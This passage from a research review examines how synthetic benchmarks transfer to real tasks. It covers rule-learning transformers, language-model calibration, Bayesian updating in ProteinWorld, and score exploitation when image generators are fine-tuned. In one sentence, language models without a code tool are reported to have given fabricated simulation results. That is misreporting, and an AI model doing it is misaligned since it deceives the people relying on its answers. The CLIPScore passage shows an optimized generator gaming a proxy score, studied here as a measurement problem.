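| Add a constant | 0.12 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Multiply by a constant | 0.03 bits | 1.17 bits |
| Multiply, then add | 1.11 bits | – |

Larger networks did not fix the failures. The error on addition with changing symbols was still 1.17 bits with 316 million parameters, and the error on "multiply, then add" was 1.12 bits with 25 million. Anyone who had tested only the first three rules with fixed symbols would have expected the fourth to work too. Dalal and colleagues leave open whether better training methods would help.

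Dalal and colleagues also gave the swap task to five general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025. The models became more certain as evidence accumulated, as they should, but were poorly calibrated. GPT-4o's entropy error was 0.60 bits, about 55 times that of the small transformer. They call this gap directional, meaning it shows which model is better calibrated but not exactly by how much. One reason is that the small transformer had been trained on this task and the language models had not.

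The measurements were also rough. For OpenAI's models, Dalal and colleagues had probabilities for only the five most likely next tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outputs. For Claude and Gemini, they sampled 20 answers per question. With 20 samples from 13 equally likely outputs, the entropy estimate is about 0.5 bits too low on average, an error nearly as large as some of those reported.

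Another difficulty is that the prompt specified that the rule was one-to-one but not that half of all rules were swaps. If a model assumed that 1% of rules were swaps, its correct answer after the three observations above would be 0.15, not 0.95. A model could therefore update its beliefs perfectly and still have a large error on this test.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, supplied the missing information. Their ProteinWorld task has eight invented classes of protein, with made-up attributes and six noisy experiments. The language model receives the prior and all the probability distributions. After each experiment it assigns a probability to every class, and the researchers compute the KL divergence from the exact posterior for the same evidence.

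Without written reasoning, all five models tested diverged substantially from the exact posterior after a few experiments. They ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an ideal agent that chose its own experiments. When models could reason before answering, the divergence stayed close to zero on the simple version of the task. Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout.

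In the hard version, the likelihood is an integral with no closed-form solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but with reasoning alone its answers were far from the reference. Models in this situation either reported fabricated simulation results or used approximations that were too crude. When Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and the divergence from the reference fell almost to zero. Success on the simple version was therefore a poor predictor of success on the hard one until the model had a suitable tool.

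Filbry and colleagues switched reasoning on or off but didn't vary its length, so their results don't show how performance changes as reasoning gets longer. They also gave the models the correct likelihoods, which are often uncertain in real research. In their second task, a game of 20 Questions, they computed the reference from the model's own probabilities, so a model with consistent but false beliefs would pass.

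### When the measure may be wrong

For images, essays and other open-ended answers, the measure of true quality may be faulty. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) started with an image generator that needs only four sampling steps. The researchers fine-tuned it in seven ways to raise three automatic scores, then sampled from each version with 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. The three scores barely changed as steps increased. Scores from HPSv3, a learned model of human preference not used in training, often fell. From 4 to 32 steps, they changed by between +1.0% and −6.8% for six of the seven versions. Yet when the researchers looked at the images, many seemed cleaner with 8 or 16 steps.

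They suggest that the average scores are less sensitive to these improvements than a human viewer is. That is possible, but HPSv3 also rose on the images they selected as examples of improvement, so the average may have fallen because other images got worse. Blind ratings of randomly chosen images at each number of steps would distinguish between the two explanations.

The fall in HPSv3 is also poor evidence of exploitation, because the original four-step generator lost 17% even without fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues think the fine-tuned versions inherited the problem.

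On some prompts with a lot of text, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose even though the images got clearly worse. In two examples, the image at 32 steps had collapsed into little more than lettering. CLIPScore rose from 0.275 to 0.324 in one and from 0.292 to 0.309 in the other, presumably because the lettering matched words in the prompt. HPSv3 fell from above 11 to 0.32 in both.

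### Designs that strengthen transfer

Experimenters can make a synthetic result more informative by increasing the difficulty in steps until the method fails. Dalal and colleagues found a sharp boundary this way, between adding a constant and multiplying before adding. Experimenters can also vary the type of error. They could test a refinement method with independent noise, errors that fall mostly on middling answers, rare exploits, and a judge that sees its own earlier comments. If the method beats the network's first answer in all four cases, the result depends less on any one guess about what real errors are like.

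Using several measures of truth helps if they have different faults. If a trained scorer serves as the truth, people can check a random sample of the answers that optimization favours most, because a fault shared by the proxy and the scorer would do the most harm there. For images, an experimenter could combine human ratings with scenes of coloured shapes, where a program can count the objects and check their positions.

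Experimenters can also predict the result of a harder test before they run it. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula passed such a test, but only within a single set-up. The GSM8K tests of Halder and Pehlevan's solvable model used a different kind of problem but checked only the general shape of the curves. In a stricter test, experimenters would state the expected turning point and a margin of error in advance, and count a result outside that margin as a failure of transfer.

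*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) offers a way to set such a margin. Researchers collect earlier tasks for which both synthetic and real results exist, measure how far apart the two were, and widen the range for the new task accordingly. Suppose there are 19 earlier tasks and the largest difference was 4 percentage points. If a synthetic test then predicts a gain of 6 points from refinement, the range for the real gain is 2 to 10, and it has at least a 95% chance of being right. (This ignores sampling error in the results themselves.)

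The guarantee requires the new task to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means it is no more likely than any of them to have the largest difference. A task harder than all the earlier ones may not meet that condition.
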